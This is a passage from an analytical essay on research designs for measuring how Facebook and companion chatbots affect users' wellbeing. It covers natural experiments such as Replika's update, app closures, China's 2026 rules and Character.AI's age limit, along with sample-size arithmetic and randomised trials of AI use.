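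The Facebook of 2005 also differs from what people use now. It had no feed ranked by an algorithm and little video, and students used it on computers rather than phones. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This figure assumes that the effect does not accumulate, but their results suggest that it grows with exposure. It also assumes that Facebook had the same effect in 2019 as in 2005, which their data cannot confirm. The estimate of 0.085 SD for those campuses at that time is much better supported.

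### Effects on a campus and effects on a person

The 0.085 SD is an average over all students, including those who never joined but could still miss parties organised on Facebook, or hear news from it through friends. The campus-wide effect is therefore

0.085 = 0.85 × effect on users + 0.15 × effect on non-users

Treating the rollout as an instrument and dividing 0.085 by the 85% who joined gives a Wald ratio of 0.10 SD. This approach requires that Facebook had no effect on non-users, which seems unlikely for a social network. Other students' use affects a person's wellbeing whether or not she uses Facebook herself, so the exclusion restriction fails even though the rollout changed only access to Facebook.

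The equation shows which pairs of effects would fit the result. The last column assumes that users and non-users were otherwise alike.

| Harm to non-users (SD) | Harm to users (SD) | What a survey comparing them would find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Users worse off by 0.10 |
| 0.085 | 0.085 | No difference |
| 0.20 | 0.065 | Users better off by 0.135 |
| 0.57 | 0 | Users better off by 0.57 |

Braghieri and colleagues consider the last row implausible, and it would mean a huge effect on people who simply had not signed up. The third row is easier to imagine. In that case, everyone would have been better off if Facebook had never come to the campus, yet a survey would find that users were happier than non-users, and any one student would be right to join.

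Experiments that pay a few people to deactivate Facebook estimate the effect of a person's own use while almost everybody else stays on the site. A student needs to know this effect when deciding whether to open an account, given that her friends are already there. A college deciding whether to allow the site needs to know the effect on everyone, which can be estimated from the rollout.

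## Possible instruments and natural experiments for companion chatbots

No published estimate of how companion chatbots affect wellbeing appears to use an instrument or a natural experiment in access. The closest is a matched comparison of Replika users on Reddit by Yuan and colleagues. They call it quasi-experimental but also say that the users selected themselves. In a natural experiment, something other than people's own choice must determine who uses the product.

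Researchers have used natural experiments to study other kinds of AI. Italy blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in the spring of 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. The petition site Change.org gave its AI tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used that gap to study petitions. The closest study in subject, *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026), compares a Chinese mental health platform that added AI with one that did not, but it measures how active the counsellors were. None of these studies measured whether users felt better or worse.

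### Why chatbots had no staggered launch

Facebook opened to one college after another, which gave researchers a comparison group for two years. But a companion chatbot runs on phones and internet connections that people already have, so a company can release it almost everywhere on the same day.

Broadband arrived at different times in different places. Columbia Business School describes a study of young people's mental health that used each town's distance from an old telecom switch as an instrument, much as Geraci and colleagues did in Britain. This would not work for Replika, because text messages need so little bandwidth that a faster connection would hardly change who uses a chatbot. The exclusion restriction would also fail, for the same reasons as in Italy.

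Most of the remaining candidates are events that took companions away or made them worse. *Disrupted Companionship* lists 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 cases users lost a companion, a model or a whole service, and in seven they could chat less or keep less of their history.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

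De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Compared with the same weeks of 2022, the negative share rose by 12 percentage points. Posts with phrases that suggested mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). The researchers attribute the distress to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual.

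The timing suits a natural experiment because the regulator did not act in response to a change in users' moods. The outcome measure is weaker because the number of posts per day quadrupled, so many of those writing in February may not have been writing in January. The researchers found that the share of posts about mental health rose roughly fivefold, but this could have happened without anyone feeling worse if distressed members had become five times as likely to post, relative to everyone else. The change itself clearly upset some people, since 60 of 100 posts that the software classed as sad blamed changes in Replika. But we can't tell from the posts what share of Replika's users felt this way, and De Freitas and colleagues concede that this part of their work cannot establish causation.

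The event is an even worse instrument for *use*. Users could still talk to their companions, and the posts do not show whether they talked less. A colder companion could also make someone unhappy without changing how long she spends with it. Subscribers had lost something they had paid for, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. No country could serve as an unaffected comparison. The order covered only Italy, where users may have lost Replika altogether, but Replika had also changed for users in other countries, such as Spain.

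De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment that analyzed responses from 320 users of companion apps. They asked participants to imagine that an update had either made their companion cold or left it unchanged. On a scale of 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 51 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. Offering a way back to the original companion reduced expected mourning for the cold one to 39. Random assignment makes this comparison causal, but participants were predicting their reactions to an imaginary event, and mourning a companion differs from being less satisfied with life.

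### Soulmate and GPT-4o

An app's closure should change use more than any other event, because everyone has to stop using it. The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. According to Scientific American, users realised it was in trouble a few days beforehand, and Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine relationships at Syracuse University, obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours.

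Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time Soulmate shut down. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship*, most described a complicated emotional loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The answers are good evidence of what the loss meant to these people, but they can't show its effect on wellbeing, because Banks had no comparison group and no measurements from before users heard the news. Soulmate also had thousands of users, according to Syracuse University, and those who hardly noticed the closure had little reason to volunteer.

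Users' attempts to rebuild their companions elsewhere also weaken the first stage. If most users had a new companion within a week, the closure changed which app they used but not whether they had a companion. Closures may not be random either. Six of the 11 withdrawals in *Disrupted Companionship* had commercial or organisational causes, and the users who remain on a failing app may be unusual.

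OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found warm, affected far more people. On 6 and 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Developers lost access to GPT-4o in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 protest posts from X. They came from only 381 accounts, and about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied the tone and topics of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, using an interrupted time series, which compares what happens after an event with the trend before it.

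These users lost GPT-4o but still had GPT-5 in the same app, so the event could show whether GPT-4o's manner mattered to people but not whether chatbots in general are good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, so it might be worth comparing changes in wellbeing between paying and free users who had relied on it. Paying users are probably more attached, though, and the comparison would still be between two models.

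*Disrupted Companionship* analyses about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, pooling data across 19 events. It controls for changes over the same weeks in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately after the events, and several kinds of distress rose more when users lost a feature that had sustained their relationship with the chatbot.

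This average is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the events. Unless users had completely lost a companion or service, an event qualified only if there was a documented negative reaction, so the average leaves out updates that nobody minded. The data also stop 14 days after each event, which is too soon to see whether people recovered.

### Outages and blocks

There seem to be no studies of chatbot outages and wellbeing. Outages are appealing as natural experiments because they happen repeatedly, usually for reasons unrelated to any one user's mood. A researcher who texted people several times a day to ask how they felt, as Kross and colleagues did for Facebook, could compare users' moods during an outage with their moods at the same hour on other days.

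An outage study would measure only the effect of losing a chatbot for a few hours, so it could not establish whether two years of using Replika had led someone to lose friends. A ChatGPT outage also interrupts work, so a user may be miserable because of a deadline rather than the loss of companionship. Studying a dedicated companion app would avoid that problem. But heavy traffic may cause some outages, and if traffic peaks on evenings when many people are lonely, such as over Christmas, the timing of those outages would be related to mood.

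People also find ways around a block. In an earlier version of their study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. They found signs that more people were using tools to bypass the ban. A block that officially lasts for weeks may therefore change use for only a few days. The ban also came when ChatGPT was a few months old and probably few Italians relied on it for company.

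### China's rules and other laws

The largest event so far took place in China, where five state agencies issued rules on 10 April 2026 for AI services that imitate human personality and sustain an emotional relationship. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors.

*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists how each company responded. Tencent's Yuanbao retired its custom characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had done the same by 15 July. The dedicated companion apps Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao stayed open with new restrictions. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, though nobody has published how many of them had a companion there.

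People who lost a companion on Doubao are an imperfect match for people who kept one on Xingye, although both groups live under the same law and read the same news. Someone who chose a dedicated companion app probably differs from someone who made a character inside a general assistant. The apps that stayed open also changed. For example, Xingye shut minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Maoxiang introduced reminders after two hours. Doubao also directed its users to Maoxiang, so some of those who lost a companion moved into the comparison group.

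Yuan, Wang and colleagues warn that the timing does not prove that the rules caused the withdrawals. But a purely commercial decision by ByteDance would be just as useful for estimating the effect on users, provided that the company did not make it because of how Doubao's users were faring.

Chen and colleagues finished their survey of older people in Guangzhou in May 2026, about two months before Doubao's characters disappeared. They could use it as a baseline and survey the same people again, if they can still reach them. However, only 168 of their respondents used AI for company, and many of those may have talked to the ordinary assistant. Just Security explains that the rule exempts question-and-answer tools, so people who chatted with the ordinary Doubao assistant could probably continue.

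A national rule applies to everyone at once, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. American states legislate at different times, so states without a law could serve as the comparison group. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, but both rely mainly on disclosures, reminders and procedures for suicidal users, which may barely reduce use. Companies can also eliminate the difference between regions by changing a product everywhere to satisfy one regulator, as Replika did.

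### Losing a companion and using one

Suppose one of these events gave a clean estimate that losing a companion lowered life satisfaction by 0.4 points. We could infer that having a companion raises it by 0.4 points only if people who have just lost one feel the way they would have felt had they never had one.

The table shows three invented cases. In each, a person who never had a companion would score 6.0, and losing one causes grief.

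| | Score with the companion | Score just after losing it | True effect of use | Effect of loss with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion helps | 6.2 | 5.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| The companion makes no difference | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| The companion harms | 5.8 | 5.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Losing the companion looks equally bad whether it was harmful or made no difference. Similarly, a smoker who runs out of cigarettes feels terrible, but this doesn't show that smoking had been good for her.

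One of the women Sixth Tone interviewed had built a Doubao character modelled on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said the chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. When the character disappeared, she was overcome with grief and paid for a replacement on another platform. If her account is right, both using the chatbot and losing it harmed her.

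The people who contribute most to these estimates are also the most attached. In a survey that De Freitas and colleagues posted in Replika forums, 101 users rated themselves as closer to Replika than to a close friend. Someone who opened the app twice a month will not grieve when it closes and is unlikely to post in the forum.

Giving up AI voluntarily for a short time can have the opposite effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. These participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, knew they would get it back, and had agreed in advance to abstain for $40 a week. Someone in love with a chatbot might well refuse that offer. The trial therefore doesn't contradict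 the reports of grief, but it does show that taking a chatbot away need not make people feel worse and that the effect depends heavily on who loses it and how.

Longer follow-up would help, because grief fades. A year after a closure, former users may be close to where they would have been without the companion, so comparing them with people who still have one would better show the effect of use. The comparison would still be imperfect, because someone who neglected her friends while she had Replika would not immediately regain those friendships after losing the app.

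A regulator deciding whether to shut down a companion chatbot with millions of attached users needs to know the effect of losing it, while a parent deciding whether to let a child start using one needs to know the effect of use.

### Just under and just over 18

Character.AI's age limit offers a different kind of comparison. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited minors to two hours a day, then imposed the full ban on 25 November.

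People aged 17 years and 11 months are much like people aged 18 years and one month, but only the older group may use a companion chatbot restricted to adults. Researchers can therefore compare wellbeing just below and just above the age limit, a method called regression discontinuity. They fit a separate trend by age on each side and measure the jump at 18. Dividing the jump in wellbeing by the jump in use gives a Wald ratio. This method is more credible than comparing users with non-users because people cannot choose their date of birth.

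Switching is the most serious problem. Suppose that 10% of people just over 18 use Character.AI and 4% of those just under 18 do, but that two-thirds of the teenagers who were shut out have moved to another companion. The gap in Character.AI use is then six percentage points, while the gap in use of any companion chatbot is only two. If using a companion lowers wellbeing by 0.2 SD, average wellbeing will be 0.004 SD lower just above 18 than just below. A researcher who divides that by the six-point gap will report a harm of 0.07 SD, a third of the true figure. Surveys therefore need to ask about every chatbot that people use for company.

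False ages shrink the gap further. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says that users can easily enter a false age on Character.AI and cites anecdotal reports that young people still get in. The company also estimates age with a model that uses people's interactions and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). The model will presumably miss some 17-year-olds and wrongly restrict some adults. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described leaving a platform over privacy and hacking concerns after it asked for a face check.

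These errors make the estimate less precise, but they don't necessarily bias it if researchers know people's real dates of birth. Using the company's own classification would be a mistake, because the users it restricts would differ from the others in ways related to their wellbeing. For example, the model may classify a 19-year-old as a minor because he writes about school and quarrels with his parents.

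Much else changes at 18. Depending on the country, people can vote, buy alcohol, gamble or borrow money, and many leave school or home at about that age. Researchers can account for the permanent differences by measuring the jump at 18 in surveys from before November 2025 and subtracting it from the jump afterwards. This does not remove the effects of other new age limits. Meta has also restricted minors' use of its AI characters, and China's rules ban virtual companions and partners for minors (CGTN, 2026). An estimate might therefore reflect several restrictions together, which is acceptable for judging age limits in general but not for judging Character.AI.

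The effect that this comparison measures also changes over time. In December 2025, people just under 18 had recently lost their companions, while those just over 18 had kept theirs, so the difference between the groups mostly reflected the effect of losing access. Someone who turns 18 in 2028 will have been officially shut out for more than two years. Comparing her with someone slightly younger will come closer to measuring the effect of gaining access, which is what most researchers want to know. But she will have had access for only a few weeks, so the comparison will miss any effect that takes years to develop.

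### How many people a study would need

Even a perfect natural experiment may be too small to detect anything. Suppose that a rule reduces companionship use from 10% of people to 7%, and that use changes wellbeing by 0.2 SD. Averaged over everyone, the rule changes wellbeing by

0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 SD

To find the sample size, take two groups of *n* people, one covered by the rule and one not. The standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/*n*) SDs. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the study to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.006 equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

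*n* = 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.006² ≈ 436,000 people in each group

The two groups together would be about twice the size of the survey that Braghieri and colleagues used to study Facebook's arrival at colleges. An effect was much easier to detect there because 85% of students joined. Detecting an average effect of 0.085 SD takes only about 2,200 people in each group, if we ignore the similarity of students at the same college.

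The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the change in use, so halving the change quadruples the sample. In all the rows below, use is assumed to change wellbeing by 0.2 SD.

| Who is in the survey | Change in use | Average effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone just under and just over 18, as in the example above | 2 points | 0.004 SD | 981,000 |
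| Everyone, when a rule cuts use from 10% to 7% | 3 points | 0.006 SD | 436,000 |
| Everyone, when a rule ends all use | 10 points | 0.02 SD | 39,000 |
| Only people who used a companion before the rule, when 30% of them stop | 30 points | 0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| Only users of an app that closes, when none of them switch | 100 points | 0.2 SD | 390 |

Roughly a million Americans turn 18 in any three months, so the first row would require surveying nearly everyone within three months of their 18th birthday. Measuring wellbeing both before and after the rule would reduce the sample needed. If scores a year apart correlate at 0.73, as Daniel Russell found in 1996 for the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, controlling for the earlier score cuts a required sample of 436,000 to about 204,000.

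With effects this small, bias is a greater danger than chance. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points on the 0–10 scale, an effect of 0.006 SD is 0.012 points. A factory closure or a bad winter in one state could easily shift that state's average by more.

Surveying only previous users makes the task manageable, at about 4,400 people in each group, though the year-long study of Character.AI users ended with 439 people, about a tenth of that number. Researchers would have to identify previous users before the rule takes effect and find similar users whom it does not cover. This design would also bring back the problem of loss, since everyone who stopped because of the rule would have had a companion taken away.

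## Randomised experiments on social media and on chatbots

Researchers who have no suitable law or outage to study can create a difference in use by assigning people at random. If a computer randomly decides who will talk to a chatbot for a month, people's earlier loneliness cannot influence the decision. Random assignment therefore makes *r* zero, apart from chance, in the formula for omitted-variable bias, *g* × *r*. It does the same for every other cause of wellbeing, including those nobody has thought to measure.

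This protection covers only comparisons between the randomly assigned groups. It weakens when more people drop out of one group than the other, and it disappears when researchers compare participants by how much they chose to chat. Both problems have come up in trials of AI use.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through advertisements on the site and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% would accept less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 each to stay off Facebook until just after the midterm elections of November 2018, and let the rest keep using it. They checked profile pages to confirm that the accounts were inactive.

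Deactivation raised an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 SD. It also freed about an hour a day, part of which people spent with friends and family.

Participants had reported their Facebook use and wellbeing before being randomly assigned, so the researchers could work out what a survey alone would have suggested. Heavier users were less happy, which agrees with the direction of the experimental result, but this association predicts a much larger gain from stopping than the 0.09 SD the experiment found. Unhappy people probably spent more time on Facebook, which would explain part of the gap. Another part could be a real effect of long-term use, because four weeks away may not undo the effects of ten years on Facebook.

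The bias here ran towards harm, whereas the bias among early users probably ran the other way. By 2018 most Americans who wanted an account had one, and the comparison was between heavy and light users.

*The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that repeated the test before the 2020 presidential election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. One group deactivated for six weeks and the control group for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users.

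These effects are small. They are also local average treatment effects, estimated for people who will give up a site for a modest sum, so they exclude the most attached users, who turn such offers down.

### Paying people to stop using AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues adapted this design for ChatGPT users, asking one group to give up AI for two weeks and a control group to give it up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group abstained completely. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group. Because some participants lapsed, this difference understates the effect of full abstention, but by no more than about a fifth.

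The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The trial also had two main hypotheses, one about loneliness and one about emotional state. The loneliness result (p = 0.028) would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after a simple correction for testing both.

People in the two-week group had more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD), but their emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not change measurably. The two-week group earned $80 for complying and the control group $5.71. This difference in payment is unlikely to explain the results, because one would expect extra money to improve people's mood before it made them less lonely.

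Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, that they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. A practical tool could plausibly reduce people's contact with others in this way. However, only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people instead, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

Attrition is a bigger worry. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the control group had less money at stake. Economists often handle such a gap with Lee bounds. The researcher equalises the completion rates by removing people from the group that kept more of them, first the loneliest and then the least lonely, and recalculates the effect each time.

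The surplus here is about one finisher in seven. If scores follow a bell curve, removing a seventh of a group from one end moves its average by roughly 0.25 SD. Adjusting for the first loneliness score reduces that to about 0.15 SD if scores two weeks apart correlate at 0.8. So if a simple comparison of finishers shows −0.10, the true effect could be anywhere between −0.25 and +0.05. These limits are worst cases. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, but that method can adjust only for characteristics they measured.

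Two weeks after the trial, when everybody could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD and, surprisingly, had not shrunk. The two-week group still reported using AI less than the control group, so the break may have changed their habits. The usage records that some participants shared are too noisy to confirm or contradict this.

The trial matches the Facebook experiments well, but it provides little evidence about companionship, because relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

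### A month of personal conversations in France

The largest trial of companionship use so far took place in France in early 2026. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), researchers asked a random half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half continued as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

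The instruction substantially increased socio-emotional use of AI. Compared with the control group, the people told to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their conversations with AI as pleasant.

The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out possible benefits and harms before the trial began, without committing to a prediction of harm. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words, or encourage them to dwell on problems. They might also make people more willing to see their friends, or replace some of those meetings.

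A trial this large can detect very small effects, so their size matters as much as their direction. With the planned 10,000 participants and a fifth dropping out, the trial was calculated to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 SD. If a fifth of the 12,365 participants dropped out, a difference of 0.04 SD would be statistically significant, even without adjusting for baseline scores. On the three-item loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, that is 0.05 points, using the SD that Hughes and colleagues found among older Americans. The results could therefore be consistently adverse even if the month made little difference to most people.

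Attrition can also easily distort estimates of small effects. Suppose that 80% of one group and 78% of the other answer the second survey. The first group then has one extra finisher in every 40. If those extra people all came from one end of a bell curve, removing them would move the group's average by about 0.06 SD, as much as the effect that the plan was designed to detect. A pilot with 1,000 people found no sign that the instruction affected who came back, but a pilot with 500 people in each group would usually miss a gap of two percentage points. The Lee bounds that the plan includes as a check are therefore essential for this trial.

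### A correlation and an experiment in one sample

The French plan contains the same comparison that made the Facebook experiment so informative. It specifies one regression for the baseline survey and another for the trial. Written for loneliness, they are

baseline loneliness = *d* × socio-emotional AI use + controls + noise

later loneliness = *b* × assignment + *p* × baseline loneliness + controls + noise

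Here *d* is the ordinary survey association and *b* is the intention-to-treat effect of being told to chat. The index of socio-emotional use adds up how often people use AI for emotional support, friendly conversation and relationship advice.

The baseline controls include how many friends people had at age 15. This is a good control because it gives some indication of how sociable a person is, and chatbot use can't have changed it. However, people may misremember their friendships at 15, and the number doesn't reflect later events such as a recent divorce.

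To compare the two coefficients, a researcher has to divide *b* by the rise in socio-emotional use, which gives a Wald ratio. Suppose that at baseline, people whose use is one SD higher are 0.15 SD lonelier, and that the instruction raises use by 0.5 SD and loneliness by 0.04 SD. The experimental effect is then 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08 SD of loneliness per SD of use, which would account for about half of the survey association.

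The other half may reflect longer use as well as selection, because the experiment covers one month, while the baseline association includes the effects of any earlier use. Some people in the survey may have been confiding in ChatGPT since 2023. Selection could also mask harm in the survey. If educated, well-connected people are the main users of AI for emotional support in France, *d* could be close to zero even though *b* shows harm.

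### What the participants knew and reported

Researchers cannot hide from participants that they are talking to a chatbot. The French volunteers knew that the study was about AI, and the half with daily conversations knew what the researchers wanted them to do. Any who hoped to please the researchers would probably have said that the conversations helped, while any who had read that AI makes people lonely may have looked for signs of loneliness. The result on dinners eaten alone is more convincing because a dinner is harder to imagine than a mood, although participants still had to remember and report those dinners.

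The question order in the trial's *Questionnaire* is a more specific reason for concern. In the first survey, people rated their life satisfaction and loneliness before they answered anything about AI. In the second, they gave these ratings after recalling on how many days they had talked to AI about their personal lives, and how often they had done so for company when nobody was available. Someone who has just counted 25 such days may well feel lonelier when she reaches the next page. The control group answered the same questions but had less to count, so the order could create a difference between the groups.

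The three-item loneliness scale also changed, from having no time frame in the first survey to asking about the past two weeks in the second. Both groups saw the same versions, so this does not bias the comparison between them, but it makes the change within either group hard to interpret.

Participants kept their own tally of conversations and reported a total at the end, and the researchers never saw the conversations. Participants received the bonus for reporting any number, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate, but they may still have wanted to look diligent. Overstated compliance does not affect the intention-to-treat effect, but it inflates the first stage. If people report 20 extra days of conversation when the truth is 10, the estimated effect per day will be half of the real one.

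The control group also kept a tally, which was sensible because otherwise only one group would have monitored itself every day. However, both groups saw a sample diary in which an imaginary person had talked to AI about personal matters on 27 of the 28 days. The control group had been told to carry on as usual, but this example may have prompted some of them to try such conversations, which would make the measured effects too small.

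The instruction also combined talking to a machine with spending time each day on one's feelings and worries. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have separated their effects. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person a little less inclined to go out or call somebody; writing in a diary might do the same.

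### People told to chat and people who choose to

As with any instrument, the difference between the French groups comes only from people who changed their use because of the instruction. The table uses invented numbers to show who these people might be.

| French adults | Share | Days of personal chat if left alone | Days if told to chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already chat daily | 5% | 28 | 28 | 0 |
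| Chat now and then | 25% | 4 | 22 | +18 |
| Never chat, but follow the instruction | 50% | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Never chat, and ignore the instruction | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction adds an average of 14.5 days per person, and 10 of those come from people who would otherwise never have had such a conversation. The trial therefore mostly estimates what happens when people with no wish to confide in a chatbot do it as a task. The instructions included a video for people who had not used AI before.

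People assigned to use a chatbot may react differently from those who start on their own, who are often lonelier. A widow who opens Replika at midnight wants company and has no one to call, while a participant who remembers at dinner time that he has not done his assigned conversation may have to give up something better to do it. If so, the French result is too pessimistic about voluntary use. It could also be too optimistic, because people who choose chatbots may get more attached to them, and a month of assigned conversations is unlikely to lead to a romantic attachment.

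The plan partly addresses this by comparing lonelier and less lonely participants. That is useful, but being lonely is different from wanting to talk to a chatbot, and some lonely people dislike the idea while others have sought one out.

The effect of telling people to chat is close to what a government needs to know if it is thinking of recommending chatbots to lonely people. This effect is less useful for judging how Character.AI affects its current users.

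### Chosen use inside a trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 28-day ChatGPT study run with OpenAI. The study randomly assigned its 981 participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

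Every participant had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, did report that people who used either voice ended up less lonely than people who used text, and that those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics. These results came from regressions that held daily chatting time constant, which is a mistake in a randomised trial when the assignment affects that time, as it did here. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes of chatting a day, and people with text averaged 4.4.

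Holding chat time constant undoes the random assignment. If two participants both chat for six minutes a day, the one assigned the expressive voice might be typical of her group, while the one assigned text chats more than most of his group, perhaps because he is having a lonely month. Comparing them would make the voice look beneficial even if it had no effect. In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness.

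Participants who chatted longer, regardless of their assigned condition, were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and individuals ranged from 1 to almost 28. The researchers had asked for at least five minutes a day, so most of the variation above that was voluntary.

Fang and colleagues controlled for initial loneliness, but events during the month could have increased both loneliness and chatting, as in a panel study. The word "randomized" in the paper's subtitle does not apply to this finding.

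The group assigned the expressive voice chatted about 40% longer than the text group but did not end up lonelier. This is only weak evidence against heavy use causing loneliness, because the difference was under two minutes a day and the voice could have had a benefit of its own that offset any harm from the extra use.

### Talking about feelings and talking about politics

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 2,028 adults were asked to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, which was either emotional and personal matters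 or British politics. Of the participants, 89% completed the four weeks.

The chatbot's warmth made no measurable difference to wellbeing. People who had the warmer versions scored the same on emotional health as people who had the colder ones (a difference of 0.00 SD, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They also scored about the same on social health, which combined loneliness with social connection (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects of warmth over a month.

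People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. Together with the French result, this suggests that daily attention to one's own problems may do some of the harm. Both groups in the British comparison used a chatbot, so chatbot use alone cannot explain the difference.

To find out whether emotional conversations were harmful or political ones helpful, the researchers turned to a second trial, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with this group, people who had political conversations for a month had better emotional health, while those who had emotional conversations for a month did not differ. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, but they acknowledge that they did not randomise people between the two trials.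 There is also an error in the figures for the gain from political conversations, which is reported as 0.09 SD with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, far from centred on 0.09.

In the trial, warmer models also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6 points out of 100, and emotional conversations increased it by 7.5 points. Some people whom surveys count as choosing AI companionship may therefore want it because of the chatbots they have already used.

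### Friendlier results from shorter trials

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable experiments. Participants felt significantly less lonely after a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the reduction was about as large as for people who had talked to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend*. The chatbot also reduced loneliness more than watching videos did. In a later study, having such a conversation every day for a week also reduced participants' loneliness.

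Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, reports that the loneliest participants benefited most. They may respond more strongly to chatbots, but the same pattern could appear because less lonely participants had little room to improve on the scale, or because the loneliest would have recovered without help. The finding is convincing only if lonely people with a chatbot improve more than equally lonely people without one.

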